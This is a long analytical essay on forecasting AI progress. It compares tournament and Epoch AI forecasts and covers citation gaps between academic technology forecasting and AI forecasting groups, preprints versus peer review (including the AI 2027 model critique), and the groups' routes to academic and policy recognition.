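The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to be too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

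### Two sets of inputs for one model

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in a year than in any earlier year. The model uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute such a system would need, then combines that estimate with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Tournament participants had already forecast some of the same inputs, so Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put their forecasts into Epoch's model.

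The inputs for algorithmic progress were in orders of magnitude per year. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so ten raised to the input gives the yearly factor.

| Source | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Tournament experts | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

Over ten years, the superforecasters' range compounds to an 8-fold to 100-fold saving in compute, and Epoch's to a saving of 126-fold to more than three-million-fold. Their spending forecasts differed even more. Epoch forecast that the cost of the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters forecast 6% to 11%. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

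Later estimates of algorithmic progress fit Epoch's range better than the tournament's. Ho and colleagues found a yearly factor of 2.8, and Whitfill and colleagues found about 3.5. Both lie inside Epoch's range and well above the tournament's. But Ho's study was partly Epoch's own work and used data up to 2023, so it is not an independent test of a forecast. The ranges also measure different things. Epoch's is an 80% interval for language and vision algorithms. The tournament's comes from a question about the compute needed to classify images in the ImageNet collection, and shows the growth implied by participants' low and high forecasts for 2024 and 2030.

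The answers to that question were low partly because it depended on a public table of results that hardly anyone was updating. Some participants thought the recorded figure might stop improving because nobody was working on it, and others thought the past rate was too fast to last. The table showed a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, so even the superforecasters' high forecasts implied slower growth than in the past.

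The evidence against the tournament's spending forecasts is stronger. Training compute grew about fourfold a year. If spending had grown by only 11%, each dollar would have had to buy 3.6 times as much computing every year, and hardware has never improved that fast for long. Longer training runs account for some of the growth in compute, but spending probably still grew faster than either group of participants expected. However, their range was for average growth up to 2050, so a long slowdown could still make it more accurate.

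The participants disagreed with Epoch about much more than a few growth rates, and they didn't believe the model even when it used their own inputs. With the inputs of those who answered a follow-up survey, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for superforecasters and 65% for experts. When asked directly, the same superforecasters and experts gave median answers of 3.75% and 16%.

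### Are curves better than experts for AI too?

The tournament somewhat supports applying the energy result to AI. Extending the trend worked at least as well as asking people, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, as the energy experts had in their field. In the ImageNet case, participants knew the past trend and chose to forecast slower progress.

But the trend rule's success is measured over all 38 questions taken together, and the institute attributes it partly to questions on which little changed or an unlikely event didn't happen. People also don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

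A forecaster must also decide which trend to extend. In April 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Extending METR's original trend, with a doubling every 207 days, also gives 3.5 hours, while the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November would have given about 7.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast was no worse than the long-run trend, but neither reflected the acceleration.

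There is no curve to compare with expert forecasts of when AI will match human workers, the question most people care about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking how reliable anyone's probabilities are. Short-term scores don't fill this gap, because people in the tournament who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not hold consistently different views about risks by 2100.

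Starting from a trend is therefore well supported for forecasting a benchmark or a price a year or two ahead, but much less so for distant milestones. Experts may be most useful when forecasters ask them questions about the technology instead of asking for the final number. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for energy technologies too new to have a cost record. They asked engineers how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then used the cost histories of similar technologies to estimate how fast the new technology would get cheaper. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

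## How far the two literatures cite each other

Lafond's review of technology forecasting partly supports the common impression that academic forecasters and AI forecasting groups rarely cite each other. The 70 entries in its published bibliography include the AI Impacts survey and a book on superforecasters by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, but nothing from Epoch AI or METR. On the other side, Sarma and colleagues cite Farmer and Lafond in their RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Sarma and colleagues treat this work as literature that would matter more if AI progress stalled.

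### What the reference lists contain

Three more of Lafond's entries concern AI. Two are 2024 preprints on how well language models forecast events, one of which Tetlock co-wrote. The third is the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments. None of the AI entries measures a trend in what AI costs or can do, although Lafond's methods would apply most directly to such trends.

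The link is weaker in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2023 systematic review of trend extrapolation by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues. They searched two databases in October 2022, found 5,498 articles and kept 25. The review covers Moore's law, Wright's law and the random walk of Farmer and Lafond. Its one connection to an AI group is a 2020 preprint on quantum computing that Jaime Sevilla wrote with Jess Riedel before Epoch AI existed.

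Wagenvoort and colleagues name AI and renewable energy in their abstract as technologies whose growth people need to forecast. Yet none of the 29 references that the economics catalogue RePEc identified in their paper is about AI forecasting. Wagenvoort's thesis cites a chapter from *Principles of Forecasting*, a 2001 handbook edited by J. Scott Armstrong.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, relies on the same handbook. It extends trends in computing, investment, data, chips and electricity to 2030, and cites Armstrong for the claim that extrapolation is a common baseline. Its bibliography has nearly 130 entries, including METR's time-horizon paper, the AI Impacts survey and *AI 2027*, but none by Wright, Nagy, Farmer or Lafond. A footnote says that exponential growth is common in technology and gives microchips as an example, but cites no source. The 62 cost series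 that Nagy and colleagues tested would have supported the point.

The omission may also affect the forecasts. Epoch AI predicts benchmark scores by fitting an S-curve to the best score at each date and drawing a 90% interval that assumes normally distributed errors. That interval could be too narrow if one year's surprise carries over into the next, as it did in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Nobody knows whether benchmark scores behave the same way, but hindcasts like theirs could help check. Epoch AI warns that the full uncertainty is larger than its intervals show. It also avoids Wagenvoort's problem with unknown ceilings, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%.

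Academics who study AI itself draw on the AI groups more. The price studies by Zhu and by Gundlach and colleagues both used data from Epoch's hub. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, cite a study by Villalobos and colleagues of when developers will run out of training data. They also complain that there is little work on forecasting AI trends. Their own model treats the history of AI as several S-curves added together:

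L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/[1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)]

L is the total number of notable AI systems by year t, and a₀ is the starting value. Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ that sets how quickly it grows. Jin and colleagues conclude that the present wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough.

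That conclusion is about how many AI systems people build, which does not necessarily track how capable those systems are. METR's time horizon, a measure of capability, grew faster after 2024. Jin and colleagues measured hardware by the average number of transistors in new graphics chips, although Epoch had estimates of the compute used to train individual models. They credit their counts of AI systems to Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's database of notable models. The study's categories match Epoch's, so it probably uses Epoch's data without naming Epoch.

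Cunningham (2025) uses experience-curve research differently in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a blog post written after a conference on AI. The post cites Farmer and Lafond alongside work by METR and Epoch. Cunningham's favourite measure of AI's usefulness is whether long-running trends, such as those in transistor density or maize yields, start to improve faster. The old cost curves then serve as a baseline for a world without much AI, and faster progress than that baseline would be evidence that AI was speeding up research. The main obstacle, as Cunningham points out, is that the data stop in 2013.

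| Work | Field | What it cites from the other field | Purpose or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafond | Academic | AI Impacts survey; two works by Tetlock and co-authors | Forecasts by experts, crowds and language models |
| Tsai and colleagues | Academic | Sevilla and Riedel's preprint | Quantum computing |
| Wagenvoort and colleagues | Academic | Nothing among the references RePEc identified | None |
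| Jin and colleagues | Academic, on AI | Villalobos and colleagues | When training data will run out |
| Zhu | Academic, on AI | Epoch AI's benchmark scores | Data for a price index |
| Epoch AI | AI forecasting | No experience-curve research | None |
| Sarma and colleagues | AI forecasting | Farmer and Lafond | What would matter if AI progress stalled |
| Cunningham | AI forecasting, blog | Farmer and Lafond | Baseline for detecting AI's effects |

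These eight works can illustrate the kinds of citation that occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common citation is, because they aren't a random sample. Cunningham's post is among them because it cites Farmer and Lafond.

Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its citations may therefore reflect the models' source material more than what AI forecasters usually read.

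### What citation indexes miss

Citation indexes miss many of the citations that matter here, although counting with them would be quicker than reading bibliographies. An index records a citation only if it contains the citing document and can match an entry in that document's reference list to a record of the cited work. RePEc, for example, gets its records from publishers, and a blog post usually has no publisher to supply one. Many posts also cite by hyperlink and have no reference list.

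RePEc's page for Lafond's review lists 25 different works, while the published bibliography has 70. The page describes the working-paper version, whose references may differ a little. It omits the AI Impacts survey, Tetlock's book, the two preprints on language models and the open letter, so anyone relying on it would conclude that Lafond cited no AI forecasting.

The index also misses ordinary academic work, including the 2018 paper on experience curves that Lafond co-wrote. If it had omitted 45 of the 70 entries at random, there would have been about a one in ten chance that all five AI-related entries were among them. The example therefore shows that the index is incomplete, but it is only weak evidence that the index omits AI work more often than other work.

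In the other direction, RePEc lists more than 80 works that cite Farmer and Lafond. Most are about energy or economics, including works on truck batteries, soybean yields and the price of coal. Only one, a 2025 preprint by Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk, is about progress in AI. The list omits Cunningham's post and the paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues, although RePEc's page for that paper includes Farmer and Lafond among its references. This may be because RePEc updates the two pages at different times.

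The index also doesn't cover forum discussions. In one, a participant cited Nagy and colleagues together with Farmer and Lafond as evidence that most industries improve steadily for decades. Another thought many of the lines in the charts levelled off, as S-curves do. They agreed that judging by eye was not enough, but neither had run a regression. They used the papers for their charts and didn't discuss the error formula, which is the part a forecaster could apply to AI. The LessWrong page that recommends Nagy's database also treats this research as a source of data.

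### Possible reasons for the gap

Incomplete indexes make citation look rarer than it is, but they can't explain citations that are missing from the bibliographies themselves. Academics may avoid citing websites and unreviewed work, though Lafond doesn't seem to, since the bibliography includes several preprints and an open letter published on a website.

Publication timing better explains why some academic reference lists omit the AI groups' work. Tsai and colleagues finished their search the year Epoch AI published its first major paper. Lafond's review first appeared in March 2025, the same month as METR's time-horizon preprint. But Epoch's paper on compute trends was three years old by then, and Lafond cited AI preprints from 2024. Timing also can't explain why AI groups overlook academic work, since the paper by Nagy and colleagues came out in 2013 in an open-access journal.

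The two fields mostly forecast different quantities, which probably helps explain why they rarely cite each other. A METR researcher who measures the length of tasks that AI can complete has no obvious reason to consult a study of solar panel prices. If this were the main cause, citations would be more common where the quantities are similar, such as the price of computing. Cunningham's post fits that pattern, because it cites Farmer and Lafond for their cost data. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates chips, investment and electricity demand, which are all familiar subjects in academic forecasting, without citing the experience-curve papers.

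Differences in vocabulary may keep people from finding work they would have used. Most of the searches by Tsai and colleagues required phrases such as "technology forecasting" or "technological forecasting", or the equivalent words in a title. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has neither "technology" nor "forecast" in its title, and AI groups more often write about timelines, compute and capabilities. One of the searches covered full texts, so it could have found some of this work.

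The search terms also included "machine learning", but only because it is a forecasting method. A search for AI in this literature will mostly find studies that use AI to make forecasts, such as one that used a neural network to predict trends in robotics.

Some authors may know about the other field and think it doesn't apply. If AI can speed up its own development, the history of chemicals and solar panels may be a poor guide to it. The RAND review's use of Farmer and Lafond suggests this view. Sarma and colleagues also argue that if powerful AI could arrive within a few years, forecasting requires constant monitoring that is "closer to quantitative finance than traditional technology forecasting". They want systems that detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends.

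The contrast with finance is weaker than it sounds. A random walk with drift is a standard model of share prices, and Farmer and Lafond applied it to technology. Lafond's bibliography also includes a 2019 paper in which he, Farmer and others used the theory of share portfolios to study how to divide investment among technologies that follow experience curves. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians, historians of technology and complex systems researchers into AI forecasting. Farmer's group at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute already combines two of the three specialities.

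Not all AI forecasters treat AI as a special case. Epoch AI assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, which is close to the academic approach. It supports that assumption by citing a general handbook and earlier AI forecasts, but not the experience-curve papers. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI didn't know those papers or didn't think it needed them.

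Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- Asking authors whether they knew a particular paper would distinguish ignorance from a judgement that it was irrelevant.
- Comparing only studies of AI prices and hardware would hold the subject roughly constant. If citation is still rare there, different quantities can't be the main reason.
- Repeating the 2022 literature search with words such as "compute" and "timelines" added would show how much relevant work the old vocabulary missed.
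- Mixed teams offer another test. If AI papers with a co-author from academic forecasting cite much more of that literature, other AI forecasters have probably not come across it.

### Did citation increase in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the table's citations between the two fields date from 2025 or 2026, including both citations to Farmer and Lafond. But seven of the eight works in the table also date from those years, so it would show mostly recent citations even if citation habits had not changed.

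RePEc's list covers a longer period. It includes roughly 70 works from before 2025 that cite Farmer and Lafond, none of which is about AI progress. It also includes 14 from 2025 or 2026, and one of these, the preprint by Douglas and Verstyuk, is about AI progress. That is consistent with a small rise, but a single paper could easily be chance, and the list leaves out the blogs and institute websites where a rise would probably appear first.

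AI forecasting has also grown, so citations could increase while the share of AI forecasts that cite academic work stays the same or falls. Measuring that share would require a complete list of each AI group's publications by year, with hyperlinks in its web pages counted as references.

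## Blogs, preprints and peer-reviewed journals

Both communities usually release their results before peer review is complete, and formal publication follows months later, if at all. The table shows how long formal publication took for eight works. Three of them come from Epoch AI: Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper on computing trends, Villalobos and colleagues' study of when training data will run out, and Ho and colleagues' paper on algorithmic progress. IJCNN, ICML and NeurIPS are machine-learning conferences that send full papers to reviewers.

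| Work | Field | First public version | Formal publication | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | Academic | Preprint, July 2012 | *PLOS ONE*, February 2013 | 8 |
| Farmer and Lafond | Academic | Preprint, February 2015 | *Research Policy*, online January 2016, in print April 2016 | 11 (14 to print) |
| Lafond | Academic | Working paper, March 2025 | Book chapter, February 2026 | 11 |
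| Sevilla and colleagues | AI forecasting | Preprint, February 2022 | IJCNN, July 2022 | 5 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | AI forecasting | Preprint, late 2022 | ICML, July 2024 | About 20 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI forecasting | Preprint, January 2024 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025 | 21 |
| Ho and colleagues | AI forecasting | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 | 9 |
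| Kwa and colleagues | AI forecasting | Preprint and web post, March 2025 | NeurIPS, December 2025 | 9 |

The two communities' delays overlap, and eight works are too few to show that either is slower. Some academic papers take longer to reach a journal than any of the three here. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer released their study of wartime production in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. Lafond's review still lists a 2020 paper by Pichler, Lafond and Farmer as a preprint.

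Review accounts for only part of the delay. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* received the AI Impacts survey on 10 May 2025, 16 months after the preprint appeared, and accepted it 90 days later. The authors may have waited to submit it or tried another journal first. *PLOS ONE* took 166 days to accept the paper by Nagy and colleagues, and *Research Policy* took 237 days to accept the one by Farmer and Lafond, including the time they spent revising it. Both manuscripts were posted as preprints within about a month of being submitted to the journals.

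It is hard to tell how much the reviewers improved these works. Between preprint and journal, the abstract by Nagy and colleagues changed only in describing Moore's law and Wright's law as "nearly the same" instead of "nearly tied". The headline dates in the AI Impacts survey did not change. METR's web post was titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the conference paper's more careful title specifies long *software* tasks, which is what METR had mostly tested. Referees often ask for that kind of change, but authors also make it unprompted.

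Villalobos and colleagues changed their forecast between the preprint and the conference version. In the 2022 preprint, they expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026. In the conference version, they expected language models to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Peer review doesn't fully explain the change, because they had reconsidered how much web text was good enough for training. Anyone who quoted the preprint's date in 2023 was using a forecast the researchers later abandoned.

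A book chapter may get less outside scrutiny than a journal article. The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI Press launches The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV* lists Lafond and Farmer among the nine editors of the book that contains Lafond's review. Others may have reviewed the chapter, but its publication alone doesn't show that they did.

### Different venues, different readers

Machine-learning conferences follow fixed schedules. Authors submitted papers to NeurIPS in May 2025 and received decisions in September. The reviewers are mostly machine-learning researchers, many of whom have also submitted papers, and the readers are largely the same people. Economists and others who study innovation read *Research Policy*, while *PLOS ONE* covers all of science. A METR result published at NeurIPS therefore reaches people who build AI models, but an economist who studies solar panels may never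 see it.

The venue also affects which mistakes reviewers are likely to notice. A machine-learning reviewer will know whether a benchmark is sound and whether the researchers ran the models fairly. A reviewer who knows experience curves is more likely to ask for a hindcast, which AI groups seldom provide.

Sarma and colleagues judged that the literature on when artificial general intelligence will arrive is mainly in organisations' blogs, online forums, prediction-market sites and self-published reports, rather than in indexed journals. They based this on sources they chose from their own knowledge of the field, not on a systematic search or a count.

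They also consider these sources highly influential in research, industry and government. One example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. Six years later, the RAND review's reference to the report still leads to a LessWrong post that describes the report as a draft.

### AI forecasts in a technology forecasting journal

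Papers on AI forecasting appeared in academic journals before any of the AI forecasting groups existed. In January 2011 *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published *How long until human-level AI?* by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. They had surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, nearly two years before publication, and most expected human-level AI within decades. The sample was small, and people who attend such a conference probably think human-level AI is achievable.

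The same journal published *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in December 2020. It reports a 2018 survey of AI practitioners. A preprint had been available since January 2019.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2021) then used a version of the Delphi method to ask experts which questions and methods AI forecasting researchers should work on first. The journal published their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, 13 months after the preprint. The experts gave high priority to validating forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet, making forecasts useful to decision-makers, and assessing how good the available measures of AI performance are. They thought statistical methods were the most promising but wanted other methods as well.

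Four years later, METR's time horizon was a serious attempt to solve the third problem, but the other two remain largely unsolved. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent validation of influential models. They also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change an outcome, because officials can't tell what to do from a probability alone.

The AI groups did not start publishing regularly in the journal after the agenda. Their later papers in the table appeared at machine-learning conferences and in an AI journal. Grace and colleagues cite the 2011 and 2020 surveys but not the agenda. Publishing in the same journal evidently did not bring the two lines of work together. Lafond's bibliography includes seven articles from *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* but none of the three AI papers. One of the seven, by Nagy, Farmer and others on long-term trends in computing,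 appeared in the same annual volume as the survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel.

### The case for publishing at once

AI can change more during a single round of peer review than most technologies do in years. Sarma and colleagues report that while they were writing their paper, between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading companies released major new models. During the paper's peer review, Anthropic and OpenAI released two more within minutes of each other. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual review of the evidence, needed two updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly edition was too slow.

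A forecaster who waited for the reviewed version of METR's paper before using its first measurement would have started from an outdated figure. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In December, the month of the conference, METR estimated nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, almost six times as long. Readers of the March web post also had METR's early warning that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 might be the better guide for forecasts.

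Authors who publish online can also correct their work quickly. Zhu revised the price index and withdrew one of its results within about three months. In journals, corrections often come as another paper. Farmer and Lafond's random walk improved on the trend line that Nagy and colleagues had used, but their preprint came out two years after the earlier article, and the journal version almost three years after it. The original article still has no note saying that Farmer, one of its co-authors, and Lafond now prefer another method.

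Supporters of web publication also point to open data and code. METR released its results, so Nguyen and Fithian could re-examine the time horizon independently. This is a good argument for openness but a weaker one for skipping journals, because researchers can publish in a journal and still share their data. Nagy and colleagues put their cost series online, and AI Impacts posted its questions and anonymised answers alongside the journal article.

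### The case for peer review

Most people who read a forecasting blog think its subject is worth their time, and those who find the idea far-fetched rarely stay to argue about the parameters. At a journal, the editor chooses the referees, not the author, and can send the manuscript to a skeptic and require the author to respond. This works only if the editor looks widely enough, since an editor at an AI journal may pick referees from the same circle that reads the blog.

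AI forecasting models need outside checks. Sarma and colleagues write that single teams or individuals usually produce the most influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test alternative assumptions. They contrast this with climate and economic modelling, where rival groups have spent decades examining one another's work.

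Journals also keep a permanent record. METR updates its web page of time horizons as new models appear, so the RAND review cites it as "updated February 20, 2026". Anyone who follows that reference now will find later figures. Articles in *PLOS ONE* stay as published, so readers can see the original predictions and their dates. This matters more in forecasting than in most fields, because a forecast is hard to score if its author can change it without notice. Web publishers could solve the problem by archiving every version, as preprint servers do.

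Another benefit is disclosure of funding. Nagy and colleagues state that Boeing paid for part of their work, and Grace and colleagues name the two funders of their survey. Epoch AI ran into trouble over disclosure with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. A journal would have asked about funding, but only when Epoch submitted a paper, and journals generally take authors' word for it.

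Referees check less than many readers suppose. They seldom rerun an analysis, and they usually work unpaid, with a few weeks to finish and other work to do. The AI Impacts article ends with a reproducibility checklist, which the authors filled in themselves. They answered "yes" to four of the five general questions and marked the other as not applicable.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

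The timeline model behind *AI 2027* is a good test of both arguments, because its authors published it online without journal review and an outsider then took it apart in public. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from METR's time horizon and extended it. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for n doublings is

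T = 10·D·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so T approaches 10·D. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start.

In June 2025, about eleven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. One of its main points was that forecasts from the accelerating curve hardly depend on what AI can do today. If the best models can do one-hour tasks, reaching a horizon of 167 hours, or a month of work, takes 7.4 doublings. That is about 24 months on the accelerating curve and 33 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months. If the best models could manage only one-minute tasks, a sixtieth as long, the steady exponential forecast would be 27 months later, but the accelerating one would be less than ten months later.

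titotal also argued that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason for choosing this curve, and that it fitted METR's earlier data badly when extended backwards. Several other curves fitted the few data points about as well and gave very different dates. The model's allowance for AI speeding up AI research also implied a history of progress that didn't match the one its authors assumed. In places the code did not do what the write-up described, and a chart that the team had shared on social media did not come from the model at all.

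Lifland replied in public, accepted several of the criticisms and defended the idea of an accelerating curve. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With median settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. The forecasters attribute most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less of it to new evidence about AI. The old model's treatment of this speedup was among the things titotal had criticised, but that doesn't prove that the critique caused the change.

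The forecasters kept the accelerating curve as their preferred option because, they argue, AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and the horizon must then be infinite. This supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Users of the new model's website can now choose a steady or slowing trend instead. The forecasters also state that only some of the settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

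A competent referee would probably have caught the most serious problems. Any referee could have asked why each doubling should take 10% less time, or what happens with a different starting horizon. A referee from academic technology forecasting would very likely have asked for a hindcast, which would have exposed the poor fit to past data. But titotal found the mismatch between the code and the write-up by reading the code, which few referees do, and no referee would have reviewed a chart posted on social media.

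Peer review would not have been faster either, since the three journals in the table took between 90 and 237 days to accept a manuscript and titotal needed about 77 days. But a referee's objections would have reached the authors before publication, while titotal's came after *AI 2027* had found a large audience. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in an interview that May that he had read it. Few readers of the scenario probably went back to read a technical critique of one of its appendices.

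More than a hundred people had commented on the scenario before its release. It isn't clear how many of them examined the timeline model closely, but the episode supports the worry that friendly readers miss things. On the other hand, titotal's critique was widely read on LessWrong, where much of the scenario's audience gathers. The community was willing to hear the criticism, but the critique depended on one outsider deciding to spend the time. Sarma and colleagues want public agencies and philanthropists to fund this work so that it doesn't depend on luck.

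Lifland had informally allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the old model. Its median with his settings was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030, and he later wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment. He does the same with the new model, moving its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, with a 10% chance of mid-2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of 2085 or later.

The forecasters moved the revised dates earlier again in 2026. The original date may yet prove closer than its replacement, even though titotal was largely right about the model that produced the original date.

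## Routes to academic recognition

AI forecasting groups can seek academic recognition by publishing in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. They also write papers with university researchers, work with professors, share their data and supply figures for official reports. Scholars recognize a result by checking it, building on it or disputing it. Policymakers and journalists can rely on a figure without doing any of that, so a mention in a government document or a newspaper is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

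Epoch AI mostly describes its aims in terms of policy. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla gives policy experts, journalists and AI developers as examples of its audience, though he also wants researchers outside AI companies to have better data. When Epoch chooses partners, it considers whether they make important decisions about AI and whether it can publish the work. Journal publication is not among its criteria. Yet Epoch also says that it is building a "shared scientific foundation" for thinking about AI and that its economic research is highly cited.

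Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that policymaking was an important way for Epoch's work to have an effect. He was disappointed that mainstream economists had done so little on AI and hoped they would do more, which is a different aim from winning academics' approval.

### Papers with university researchers

The best-documented joint paper is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Seven of its nine authors list Epoch as an affiliation. Of these, Tamay Besiroglu also lists MIT's FutureTech group, and David Atkinson also lists Northeastern University. The remaining two authors, Zifan Carl Guo and Neil Thompson, list only MIT.

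The paper compares AI with older kinds of software, much as academic forecasters compare solar panels with other technologies. It draws on Thompson's earlier study with Yash Sherry of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of these families had improved faster than computer hardware, while many others had barely improved. In the fields that Ho and colleagues review, better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling the available computing power every one to two years. For language models, they estimated a doubling about every eight months.

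Other researchers then tested the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares its own measurements with a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in ten years, which matches the rate Ho and colleagues found. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as small as 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the measured gain (in logarithmic terms) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

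These results support Davidson's suggestion that many improvements work only at large scale. They also make a steady yearly rate look less suitable for forecasting, because the next large gain may depend on another rare design change. The criticism is a form of scholarly recognition, since the researchers thought the earlier estimate was important enough to re-examine.

### People and data

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, Tetlock, is a university professor, and the institute continues his academic research on forecasting. It also issues numbered working papers, as university institutes do.

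Academic links that depend on individuals can be short-lived. Sevilla started collecting data on AI models while he was a doctoral student, and Besiroglu connected Epoch with MIT. But Besiroglu and three colleagues later left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, which studies AI safety.

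Shared data can reach many more researchers than joint papers can. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites Epoch's database of notable models, its price figures and its study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030. Academic studies of AI prices also use Epoch's data, and Epoch worked with Stanford's AI Index on a report about the cost of developing AI. But researchers can use a database without checking it. For example, an economist who downloads a training compute estimate may well accept Epoch's guess about how many chips the developer used.

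### Use in official assessments

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Ho was in the writing group, and Sevilla and Lifland were informal reviewers.

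All three charts in the section on AI capabilities by 2030 use data from Epoch or METR. The section also quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, including a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Both scholars and officials read the draft. The senior advisers included Acemoglu, whose low estimate of AI's economic effects Erdil had criticised. But they reviewed a summary of the evidence, which doesn't require repeating the original analysis.

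Readers of such a summary can miss important qualifications. Bengio and colleagues, who appear to use Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, begin the section by projecting that efficiency will improve two- to sixfold every year. They explain only later that the estimate was threefold and that the data could not rule out the wider range. Over five years, twofold annual growth compounds to 32-fold and sixfold annual growth to nearly 7,800-fold.

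The history of other technologies has a much smaller part in the section. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, each with a historical parallel:

| AI progress by 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|
| Stalls | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Slows | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

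The parallels show that each path is possible. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't estimate how often past technologies followed each path. Academic forecasters' data could help produce that estimate.

Governments also use the groups' work directly. A 2023 US executive order placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Sevilla told Filan he suspected that officials had chosen the number by looking at Epoch's data. Epoch has also advised the EU's AI Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

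### Oxford takes up AI

Some academic forecasters are moving towards the AI groups' subject. The Oxford Martin School (2025), which supports research across the university's departments, announced a Programme on Forecasting Technological Change on 10 October 2025. It was one of four programmes the school chose from more than 60 proposals. The programme's leaders are Lafond, Farmer and Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data.

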